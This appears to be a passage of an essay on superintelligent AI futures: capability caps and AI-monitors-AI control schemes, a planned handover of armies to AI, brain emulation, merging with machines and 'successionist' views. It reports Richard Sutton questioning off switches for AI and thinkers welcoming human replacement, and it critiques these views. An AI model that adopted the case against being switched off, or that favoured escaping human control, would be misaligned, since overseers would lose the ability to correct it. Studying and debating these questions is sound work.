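Mowshowitz doubts that any laboratory has a lasting alternative to handing control to machines. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have nothing better to offer, and hope to work out something democratic later with help from wiser AIs. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan". The alternatives he has seen are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he accepts is not building superintelligent AI, though he would welcome a better idea.

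In Barak's proposal, people would use AI to monitor and control AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones that no misaligned system could endanger the world. This arrangement is unstable because it works only as long as the lead lasts. Barak himself thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that the proposal needs a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

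OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed their own cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could slip out of control if it went too far beyond human understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it.

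They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also leave open where the first limit would be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

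Amodei published a stricter proposal a few hours earlier. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

These proposals answer Mowshowitz only in part. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman wants the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. If the limits rise until AI is far beyond human understanding, the companies will only have postponed the problem, though the delay would still be valuable if people used it to learn which systems they could trust. Keeping the limits well below that level would in effect mean accepting Mowshowitz's plan. The third possibility is that human abilities improve enough for people to keep understanding AI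 as the limits rise.

One group has written such a postponement into a plan that ends with a handover. The AI Futures Project, whose members include a former OpenAI governance researcher, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a forecast. According to @IT's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, an article in the Japanese technology press, the plan runs as follows:

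- **2029:** The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while people go on using existing ones.
- **2030 to 2039:** A consortium of most countries holds AI at the level of top human experts. In the later years researchers perfect ways to train honest, altruistic systems and verify that they are safe.
- **From 2040:** Governments relax the limits and transfer control of infrastructure and the armed forces to AI, provided that the safety checks have succeeded.

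This plan at least makes clear where it leads, and it puts the irreversible step last. Its weak point is that AIs would check each new generation of AIs, so by the time governments gave up their armies, they would be relying heavily on safety assessments made by AIs.

### The case for government by machine

Hardly anyone in this dispute openly defends a full handover, but the idea has a long history. In a conversation with Hedges, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore links Silicon Valley's version to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers and scientists to run society. *Obsolete* points to Iain Banks's science fiction, which Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all cited as an inspiration. People in Banks's novels live in freedom and plenty, while vastly intelligent machines called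 Minds make the major decisions.

One argument for letting machines govern is that people have governed badly. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials who feared their superiors inflated their harvest reports. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. A machine that estimated harvests from satellite images would have no career to protect and nothing to gain from a bribe. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2016 that people pay between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion in bribes each year, about 2% of the world's output.

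Machines can also make better decisions than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared the bail decisions of New York judges with the predictions of an algorithm. They estimated that following the algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime.

Handing decisions to machines might even lead to fewer wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. One of his answers is that they hide their strength and bluff about it. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. After costs, the first can expect 50 from a war and the second 30, so both prefer any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if the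 first country wrongly thinks its chance is 90%, it will insist on at least 80. The second will offer no more than 70, and they will fight. Machines that could inspect each other's forces might agree on the odds and settle.

*Obsolete* rejects a handover but explains how decent people could arrive at one. If robot surgeons became better than human surgeons in every way, it might become wrong to let a human operate. The same could then happen in one field after another, until leaving humans in charge seemed reckless.

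### Mistakes, and who can correct them

All these benefits depend on the machine having the right goals and keeping them. Nobody could bribe it, but somebody might tamper with its training, and one hidden change could affect every office in the country, whereas a bribed clerk affects only one. The argument about war also has a weakness. Fearon also explained that states fight when they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain after the balance of power shifts. If machines improved quickly, that balance could shift much faster than it does now.

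From 2015 the Australian government used an automated system, known as "robodebt", to find people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and rightly claimed benefits for the other six, seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and received a demand for repayment. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

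The software was crude, and ministers and officials kept it running despite warnings, so the case is also evidence against human government. But people also stopped it. Claimants sued, the government conceded that the method was unlawful, and a royal commission later questioned ministers under oath. A defender of machine government could reply that a reliably good machine wouldn't need accountability, which is only a means to good conduct. But nobody could be confident that a machine was reliable unless people could still investigate it and act on what they found.

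The value of being able to take back control depends on how likely the machine is to fail. For example, people might govern well enough to produce 100 units of well-being a year for 50 years, while a machine has a 90% chance of producing 130 a year and a 10% chance of producing nothing. If people can still replace the machine, they do so after one bad year.

| | The machine governs well (90%) | The machine governs badly (10%) | Expected total |
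|---|---|---|---|
| People govern | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Machine governs, but people can replace it | 6,500 | 4,900 | 6,340 |
| Machine governs permanently | 6,500 | 0 | 5,850 |

With these invented numbers, even a permanent handover does better than human government, so the case for it deserves an answer. But a handover that people can reverse does better still, unless supervision reduces what a good machine achieves by more than about 8%. A higher chance of failure would justify more supervision. The example also assumes that people would notice within a year if the machine governed badly, and that they would still know how to govern themselves. If they had lost those abilities, as the dam engineers did, the power to replace the machine would not help them.

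Better judgement also does not settle what a machine should aim for. An algorithm can predict which defendants will miss their court dates, but somebody has to decide how many people it is right to jail to prevent one crime. Perhaps a very wise machine could work out what people would choose after long reflection. But if people could not reject its answer, they would have no way to discover that it had misjudged them.

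Democracies already delegate important tasks while keeping control of the goals. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The government still sets the inflation target, and the law lets it take back control of rates in extreme circumstances. Amodei's distinction between automating tasks and governing people is similar, but it can be hard to apply. Deciding how much water to release from a dam is a technical task that also determines who bears the risk of a flood.

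Amodei's argument from legitimacy is less decisive if voters choose a handover in a referendum, because that would be an act of self-determination. Obsolete contrasts individuals who hand over particular decisions with a tiny group of technologists who hand over everyone's decisions permanently. A referendum would answer the objection to the tiny group but not the one to permanence, since people born later would be bound by a vote they had no part in. A country could avoid this by handing over decisions for ten years at a time, as long as it kept enough people who could take them back.

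## Becoming the successors: merging with machines and copying minds

People could try to become the machines instead of trying to keep control of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, but he did not want to be left behind by them. In *After Life* (1989), he complains that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk.

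Moravec thought milder improvements would not be enough. Genetically engineered people would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second. A human brain in a robot body would be no more intelligent than before. So he looked for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

### Moravec's operation

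Moravec imagines a patient lying awake in an operating theatre, with only the skull numbed, next to a computer that could run a human mind but has no program yet. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec has a robot surgeon work through the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. In *After Life* it goes layer by layer, but the steps are much the same:

1. The surgeon scans some tissue and writes a program that models it. Surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with those of the living neurons until they match. A good match should show that a machine can do the neurons' job.
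2. The patient presses a button that connects the program in place of the tissue, then releases it and presses again. If the patient notices no difference, the swap should be harmless to experience as well as to behaviour.
3. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next piece. Because the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, there is no obvious moment at which one person dies and another begins.
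4. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects the old body and attaches the computer to a new one. If the patient is still there, a person can survive without any of their original matter.

The button test can't show whether machines have experiences. If the program sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the rest of the brain will behave as before, including the parts that control speech. The patient would therefore say "no difference" even if the program felt nothing.

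The third step has a different weakness. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the surgeon would need 860 million swaps of 100 neurons each. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough of them does. The patient might likewise gradually cease to exist over millions of swaps, even if no single swap was fatal. Moravec's defenders can reply that neurons replace most of their own molecules over the years and nobody thinks this kills anyone. But the same living cells survive that process, whereas the operation would replace them.

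Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) includes a question, drafted by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, about whether gradual replacement solves the problem of identity or only makes a copy easier to accept. Moravec does not think the replacement has to be gradual. He thinks a machine could also scan the whole brain at once and quickly build a copy, which would be the same person just as much as the result of gradual replacement.

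### Is the copy you?

That confidence rests on a view Moravec calls "pattern identity". On this view, a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and the material that carries it is "mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence, which remains the same sentence however many books contain it and disappears only when the last copy does. The rival view, "body identity", is that a person is a particular physical thing, so a machine that scans people, destroys their bodies and builds duplicates elsewhere kills the people it scans.

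Suppose a machine scans and destroys a traveller, then builds one duplicate in Oslo and another in Rome. Moravec says the traveller survives in both. In his view, if one duplicate died immediately, nothing would be lost, because everything the traveller might have done would still be possible. But if the two lived apart for a year and somebody then killed one, he would consider that the murder of a unique human being.

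This is hard to reconcile with ordinary logic. If the traveller is both the person in Oslo and the person in Rome, those two must be the same person, yet one can have a toothache while the other feels fine. A sentence can be in two places at once because no copy of it has anything to lose, but the duplicate in Oslo can lose her life. A second after arriving, she would probably not be consoled to hear that her death would be no loss because the one in Rome would survive. Moravec would say that her fear evolved when people had only one copy and no longer fits her situation.

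The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to take such fears seriously in *The Self and the Future* (1970). In his example, somebody tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that your memories will first be replaced with another person's. Most people would still be terrified, which suggests that they expect to feel whatever happens to their body, even if it has someone else's memories. Eric Olson defends a version of this view in *The Human Animal* (1997), arguing that people are living organisms. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues instead that survival depends on enough of the brain continuing to support consciousness. On either account, an upload would be somebody new with your memories.

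Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that duplicates are a problem even when the original brain tissue is kept. He imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into the body of one of his brothers, with both halves able to support his memories and character. If only one transplant worked, he would survive. If both worked, he couldn't be two people, and there would be no reason why he should be one of them rather than the other. But a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is not identity but that somebody in the future has the right connections to your memories, intentions and character, whatever causes those connections. On this view, being destroyed and copied would be about as good as ordinary survival.

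| | Pattern view | Body or brain view | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan destroys the brain and a machine builds one copy | You survive | You die | About as good as surviving |
| The machine builds two copies | You survive in both until they diverge | You die | Neither copy is you, but it is about as good as surviving |
| The scan spares you, and you die a year later | A unique person dies | You die | The copy keeps most of what matters, but not your last year |

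Parfit's conclusion is hardest to accept when the scan leaves the original alive. In his example, the scanner damages the traveller's heart, and he learns that he will die within days while his healthy replica continues his life on Mars. Parfit thought the traveller should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, but few people in his position would stop wanting treatment for their heart.

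The arguments leave doubt about whether a copy would be the same person, so whether copying is worth the risk depends largely on who is choosing. Someone about to die anyway loses very little by being copied, even if the copy turns out to be someone else. A healthy person who gets a destructive scan to keep up with machines might be committing suicide and leaving everything to another person.

### How close brain emulation is

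Nobody can carry out any version of Moravec's operation yet. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation only if the same internal causes produce them. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the author convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the author would have the memory or know that it was missing.

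The usual starting point is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The largest map of a whole brain so far, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). It also contains 124 million synaptic connections, and seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images (Innovate UK, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). The other figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the worm's neuron count, which comes from The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

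| | Neurons | Mapped in detail | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movements |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord | Parts of feeding, grooming and vision |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain | The number of neurons, with guessed wiring |

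A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly map. When the data from the human sample were published, experts had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, and each had taken more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

AI is rapidly reducing that labour. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with human checking alone costing between $7 billion and $21 billion. It estimates that better microscopy, coloured protein labels and automatic tracing could now do the whole job in about five years for $100 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same price per cubic millimetre a human map would cost around $240 billion.

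A map still leaves out much of what a brain does. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues got a fly model to work in 2024 despite this. They gave every neuron the same properties and took the strength of each connection straight from the map. In simplified form,

input to neuron i = w × (Aᵢ₁s₁ + Aᵢ₂s₂ + …)

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of connections from neuron j to neuron i, counted as negative if j inhibits i. The term sⱼ is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 otherwise, and w is one constant for the whole brain. A neuron fires when its input builds up to a threshold faster than it leaks away. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the circuits for feeding, in a pattern reasonably close to recordings from real flies.

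In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The animated fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims than the announcement. The company used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and chose by hand how they affected the body. Separate software, trained to imitate walking flies, moved the legs. The fly's vision hardly affected its behaviour, and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

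Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, soon showed that the walking proved little. Her team connected a virtual fly body to the wiring of a roundworm and trained the combination to walk too, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine it was fair to say that the company's fly was not a full copy. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse within two years, The Decoder reports.

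Researchers at Fudan University in China have already simulated 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as a person has, on about 14,000 processors. But they estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation doesn't contain any person's memories. Asimov Press also notes that they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has.

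To correct errors like these, Moravec's surgeon compares each piece of the program with living tissue. Researchers can't do this for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that the best recordings in mice covered about 1%. Mapping every connection also requires chemically preserving a dead brain and cutting it into very thin slices. The first human upload would therefore probably be a copy of someone who had died. Unlike Moravec's patient, that person couldn't have pressed a button to test the copy, and their train of thought would have been interrupted. Anyone who holds the body view would have no reason to want such an upload for themselves.

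The Asimov Press essay predicts that many readers will live to see a human emulation, probably within the next few decades. Designed AI could surpass people much sooner, according to Paul Christiano's forecast. That AI might then speed up brain research enormously, but people would be relying on it to make them its equals.

### Sam Altman's merge

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a looser kind of union. He argues that if humans and superhuman AI both want to be the dominant species, and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He would prefer "one team" whose members care about one another, so he considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might act as a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.

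Altman defines a merge very broadly, so that it covers both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. Those examples sound more like people losing control of their lives than gaining the powers of a machine. Joining one species would not necessarily end the conflict either, since humans have fought one another throughout their history. *We're not in the merge* (Hudson, 2017) also points out that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

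Sam Altman has described the merge with machines differently over the years. According to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), an essay in The Nation by the philosopher Émile Torres, Altman said in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. Torres's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, in Truthdig, reports that in 2018 Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised after death. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. In 2026 he told *The New Yorker* that winning would mean that "people crazy uplevel", but on 1 May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

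The last statement need not contradict the others, because augmenting people is one form of merging. It would also fit his recent proposal to let AI become more capable as human abilities improve. *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly suggests that people may need to merge with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

Current hardware is far from capable of that. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink that has 1,024 electrodes and has let paralysed people control a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. That can transform the life of someone who cannot move. But Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from 17 languages, that ordinary speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a healthy person could give a chatbot information faster by talking to it.

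### Competing with machines built for the job

Even a perfect merge might not save anyone from displacement. Moravec dismissed the genetically engineered superhuman as a "second-rate kind of robot", because its designers would have to build everything out of protein. An emulation has a similar handicap, because it has to reproduce a brain that evolved to find food and mates, whereas a system built for bookkeeping needs only what helps with bookkeeping.

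The Fudan simulation gives a rough idea of the gap. It ran up to about 120 times slower than a real brain, so simulating an hour of brain activity could take five days. If each processor cost a dollar an hour to rent, that simulated hour would cost about $1.7 million, even with the simplified wiring. Cheaper processors would reduce this cost, but also the cost of purpose-built AI.

Moravec answered that uploads could be modified to run a thousand times faster, put off boredom, enlarge their memories and borrow skills from other minds. At that speed a month would feel like more than 80 years. But he also expected people to find borrowed talents so useful that in the long run they would "remember mostly other people's experiences", until their minds broke up into fragments that combined and separated again. An upload would fall behind if it refused such changes, but if it accepted them all,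 it might win with little of the original person left. By Parfit's standard, too, survival would weaken as the connections to the earlier person disappeared.

A better reply is that uploads need not outperform every machine. They could own property, hold office or supervise AI, and thinking fast and being trustworthy might be enough for that. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. But copying would hurt uploads who had to work for a living. One excellent lawyer could become ten thousand, all competing for the same clients, and the economist Robin Hanson expects such competition to push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy.

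### Who would get to merge

Proposals to go beyond the human usually present the change as inevitable and universal, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026). In *The Nation*, Torres rejects the claim that it would be universal, pointing out that technology billionaires already live in gated communities and buy apocalypse bunkers. Torres is sure these billionaires will never let the masses join them in a digital afterlife.

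How billionaires live now is weak evidence for that prediction. Companies that sold uploading would want customers, and Altman told *The New Yorker* that he wanted the "insane sci-fi future" to come true "for all of us". Prices can also fall a long way. The first human genome cost nearly $3 billion to sequence, and laboratories now charge less than $1,000. A similar fall would cut the cost of a $240 billion brain map to about $80,000, which a health service might pay for some patients.

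Torres's question about who would own the computers is harder to answer. A brain map is a single purchase, but an upload has to keep paying for processors and electricity to go on thinking. People who had lost their wages to machines would have trouble paying, and whoever owned the hardware could pause, edit or copy them without asking. In Truthdig, Torres imagines autocrats torturing digital people forever. Laws could give uploads a right to run and protect them from tampering, but the people who needed those rights most would have little power to demand them.

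Many people, including Torres, would refuse to merge under any circumstances. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in The Nation, predicts that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If he is right about the advantages of merging, a lawyer who didn't upgrade could lose clients to upgraded colleagues as well as to machines. A free upgrade would help her only if she were willing to take it.

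## The case for welcoming machine successors

### Machines as children

People who refused to merge with machines might be overtaken by them, but some thinkers see little to regret in that. When the writer Charles Platt interviewed Hans Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, he suggested that very intelligent machines would bring about humanity's demise. Moravec would not call it a demise. He described robots as "a continuation of us" and compared them to a new generation of children, whose arrival nobody regards as the extinction of the adults.

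Moravec did not expect anyone to force machine successors on people. Customers would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that talks like a friend, and finally one intelligent enough to explain why something they want to do is a mistake. Yet in the same interview he said that progress is "inflicted on people", as natural evolution is. Both can be true, because each household can choose a better robot without choosing the combined result of everyone's purchases.

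Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, reached a similar view by starting from medicine. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) expected people to replace their worn-out organs and then parts of their brains until they had turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for new minds that might think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year.

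The article treats replacing a person's brain piece by piece and building a mind from scratch as the same thing. Someone whose brain is gradually replaced has some claim to still be the same person at the end, but a mind that engineers build from scratch is not a later version of anyone, so there must be some other reason to count it as family.

Being made by humans is not enough to make machines humanity's descendants, since humans also made landmines. Shared genes are not necessary either, since adopted children belong to their families without them. Shared culture is a better candidate. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be okay if humans did not survive at all, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But an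 AI could know everything people cared about without caring about any of it, and that knowledge alone would not make it a descendant, just as reading a family's diaries does not make a burglar a relative.

*Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways chimps might be succeeded. In one, they gradually evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might never have become what they are without the chimps, but few people would call them the chimps' descendants. The humans would be descendants because each generation bore the next and closely resembled it. An AI trained on human writing falls somewhere between these two cases.

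An appeal to family is also awkward for people who object to speciesism. If parents may favour their children simply because they are theirs, people may presumably favour human children over machines. If that favouritism is wrong, being humanity's offspring gives machines no better claim to the Earth than equally good machines built by aliens would have. Kinship may well console people who already feel it, but it gives nobody else a reason to feel the same way.

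### Would parents accept any child?

Richard Sutton thinks people should treat AIs more like children than like tools. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

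Few parents would want an off switch for their child, but they can manage without one. A child is weak for many years, and a grown child who turns violent has to deal with the police, the courts and millions of other adults of about the same strength. A superintelligence might face nothing comparable. Comparing the machine to a child also assumes that it is a moral patient. If it has no experiences, switching it off would not harm it.

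Sutton advises people to raise AIs well. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview published in Japanese, he says that children learn compassion, fairness and cooperation from parents who show these qualities, and that AIs could learn them the same way. He warns that people who treat AIs as adversaries may create systems that resist them.

Good examples work on human children partly because children are born ready to follow them. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, Donald, and treated them as similarly as they could. After nine months Gua had not learned to say a word, while Donald had started to imitate her bark for food. An AI is in some ways even less like a human child than Gua was, but its developers choose much of its nature as well as its upbringing, so they have more influence over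 its character than any parent has over a child's. Minsky saw the problem this creates, and asked how many mind-children people should make, what they should know, and "who should decide their attributes".

In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people need not be comfortable with AI successors even if AIs count as part of humanity. Nazis were human too, he said, and people would worry about handing power to a generation of them. Patel would not plan a child's whole career, but he would try to raise the child to be honest and refuse to do harm, and he wants the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said people can still give their own children a good education.

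Moravec's comparison of machines to our children suits a slow change in which people live out their lives while their machines gradually take on more, but not one in which machines push the living aside. Even a well-loved child has to wait for an inheritance. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will named him.

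### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Sutton also has an argument that does not depend on machines being family. He told Patel that succession will happen in any case, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how anyone should run it.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
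4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion.

The first step describes the present, though it must stay true for as long as the others take. The other three are forecasts. Sutton calls the four "clear and sure to happen", but small doubts about each step compound. If each had a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, all four would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being right. Sutton has been less sure about timing. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* repeats his estimate of a one in four chance of something resembling general human-level AI by 2030, and one in two by 2040.

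Countries that disagree about how to run the world can still agree on a single danger. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Agreement was easier in that case, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and no country expected to dominate the world by cheating. So the disagreement Sutton cites in his first step makes halting superintelligence difficult, but far from impossible.

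The last step is roughly true between species, since chimpanzees survive where humans let them, but it is much less true among humans. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, urged the American government not to drop it on Japan without warning. The scientists understood the weapon far better than the politicians, who used it anyway. Sutton could answer that the scientists were only a little cleverer than the people giving the orders, and that a much larger gap in intelligence would eventually bring power. He may be right, but then the argument depends on how large the gap becomes and how long people can keep an advantage in ownership and law.

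His conclusion is also very broad. It would be true whether unconscious machines killed everyone next year or people enhanced their own minds over a thousand years. Knowing that one or the other will happen isn't enough to judge whether to welcome it, because the two futures have so little in common.

### Why being inevitable does not make it good

When pressed, Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he was trying to be realistic before asking how people should feel about it. He has been more enthusiastic on other occasions. The National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called succession an "unalloyed good" in a talk there.

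People know they will die, and they still go to the doctor. An inevitable event can come sooner or later, gently or horribly, and the difference is worth a great deal of effort. If anything, the range of outcomes that Sutton admits is a reason to work hard for a good one. Patel drew the same lesson from Russian history. Someone living under the tsar might have badly wanted change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting it, since the Bolshevik Revolution was also change.

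Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons, or even over their own governments, so they have less to lose than they suppose. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to something different. He also warned against feeling entitled, as though arriving first gave one species on one planet the right to have things its own way forever. People would do better, he said, to pursue goals they can control, such as looking after their families, because trying to dictate the whole future is aggressive and leads to conflict.

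The warning about dictating the future is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the people building superintelligence. A company that creates humanity's successor imposes its choice on everyone, including families who only wanted to be left alone. Whether those families have clean water and somewhere to live also depends on who ends up in control. A voter who can occasionally remove a government has much more say than someone who can never remove those in power.

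Sutton then told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if succession is inevitable, people cannot refuse it and can at most agree to how it happens.

In politics Sutton favours what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. BetaKit reports that in a 2025 speech he compared three responses to AI (letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power, and efforts to align AI with people's goals) to tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech. He considers all of them forms of centralised control driven by fear. His objection has some merit, since a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could abuse its power. But cooperation lasts only while each side has something the other wants, and people might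 not have that for long. Sutton himself conceded that humans often "suck" at cooperating.

Sutton still held this view in his 2026 talks, though he did not always bring it up. His abstract for a talk at a mathematics institute at UCLA, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), again calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He had urged the same attitude on an audience in Shanghai in September 2025, after presenting the four steps, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His 2026 lecture at MIT was about how to build learning machines, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

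Sutton sounded more reassuring on another occasion in 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, one of the venture capital firm's partners asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, achieved all its goals. He replied that he didn't think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them. He had reason to say this to investors, but it is consistent with his forecast, because people could lead interesting lives in a world that machines controlled.

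### The four stages of the universe

Sutton asks people to step back from being human and consider events from the universe's point of view. He told Patel that he sees four great stages: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it quickly and deliberately, and the minds they built could design others.

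Sutton's plan for AI reduces this contrast. As The Tech describes it, he wants a mind that starts with no specific knowledge of the world and learns everything from experience, perhaps with a core of about five pages of code. Its designers might understand all of that code, but they would understand the concepts and habits the mind later acquired no better than parents understand a teenager's, and possibly worse.

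The earlier stages are also poor precedents for replacement. Stars remained after planets formed, planets remained after life appeared, and almost everything alive still depends on a star. If the pattern suggests anything, it is that designed minds would join living things rather than replace them.

In the *Wall Street Journal* interview, Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, their disappearance "would be OK".

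The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase, the point of view of the universe, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) to mean that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Anyone who takes this view has to count machines that can suffer or enjoy their lives, and has to keep counting eight billion people at full value. Sutton's condition therefore does not answer the hard questions of what makes one universe better than another and why the better one has no room for humans.

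### Nick Land's machine future

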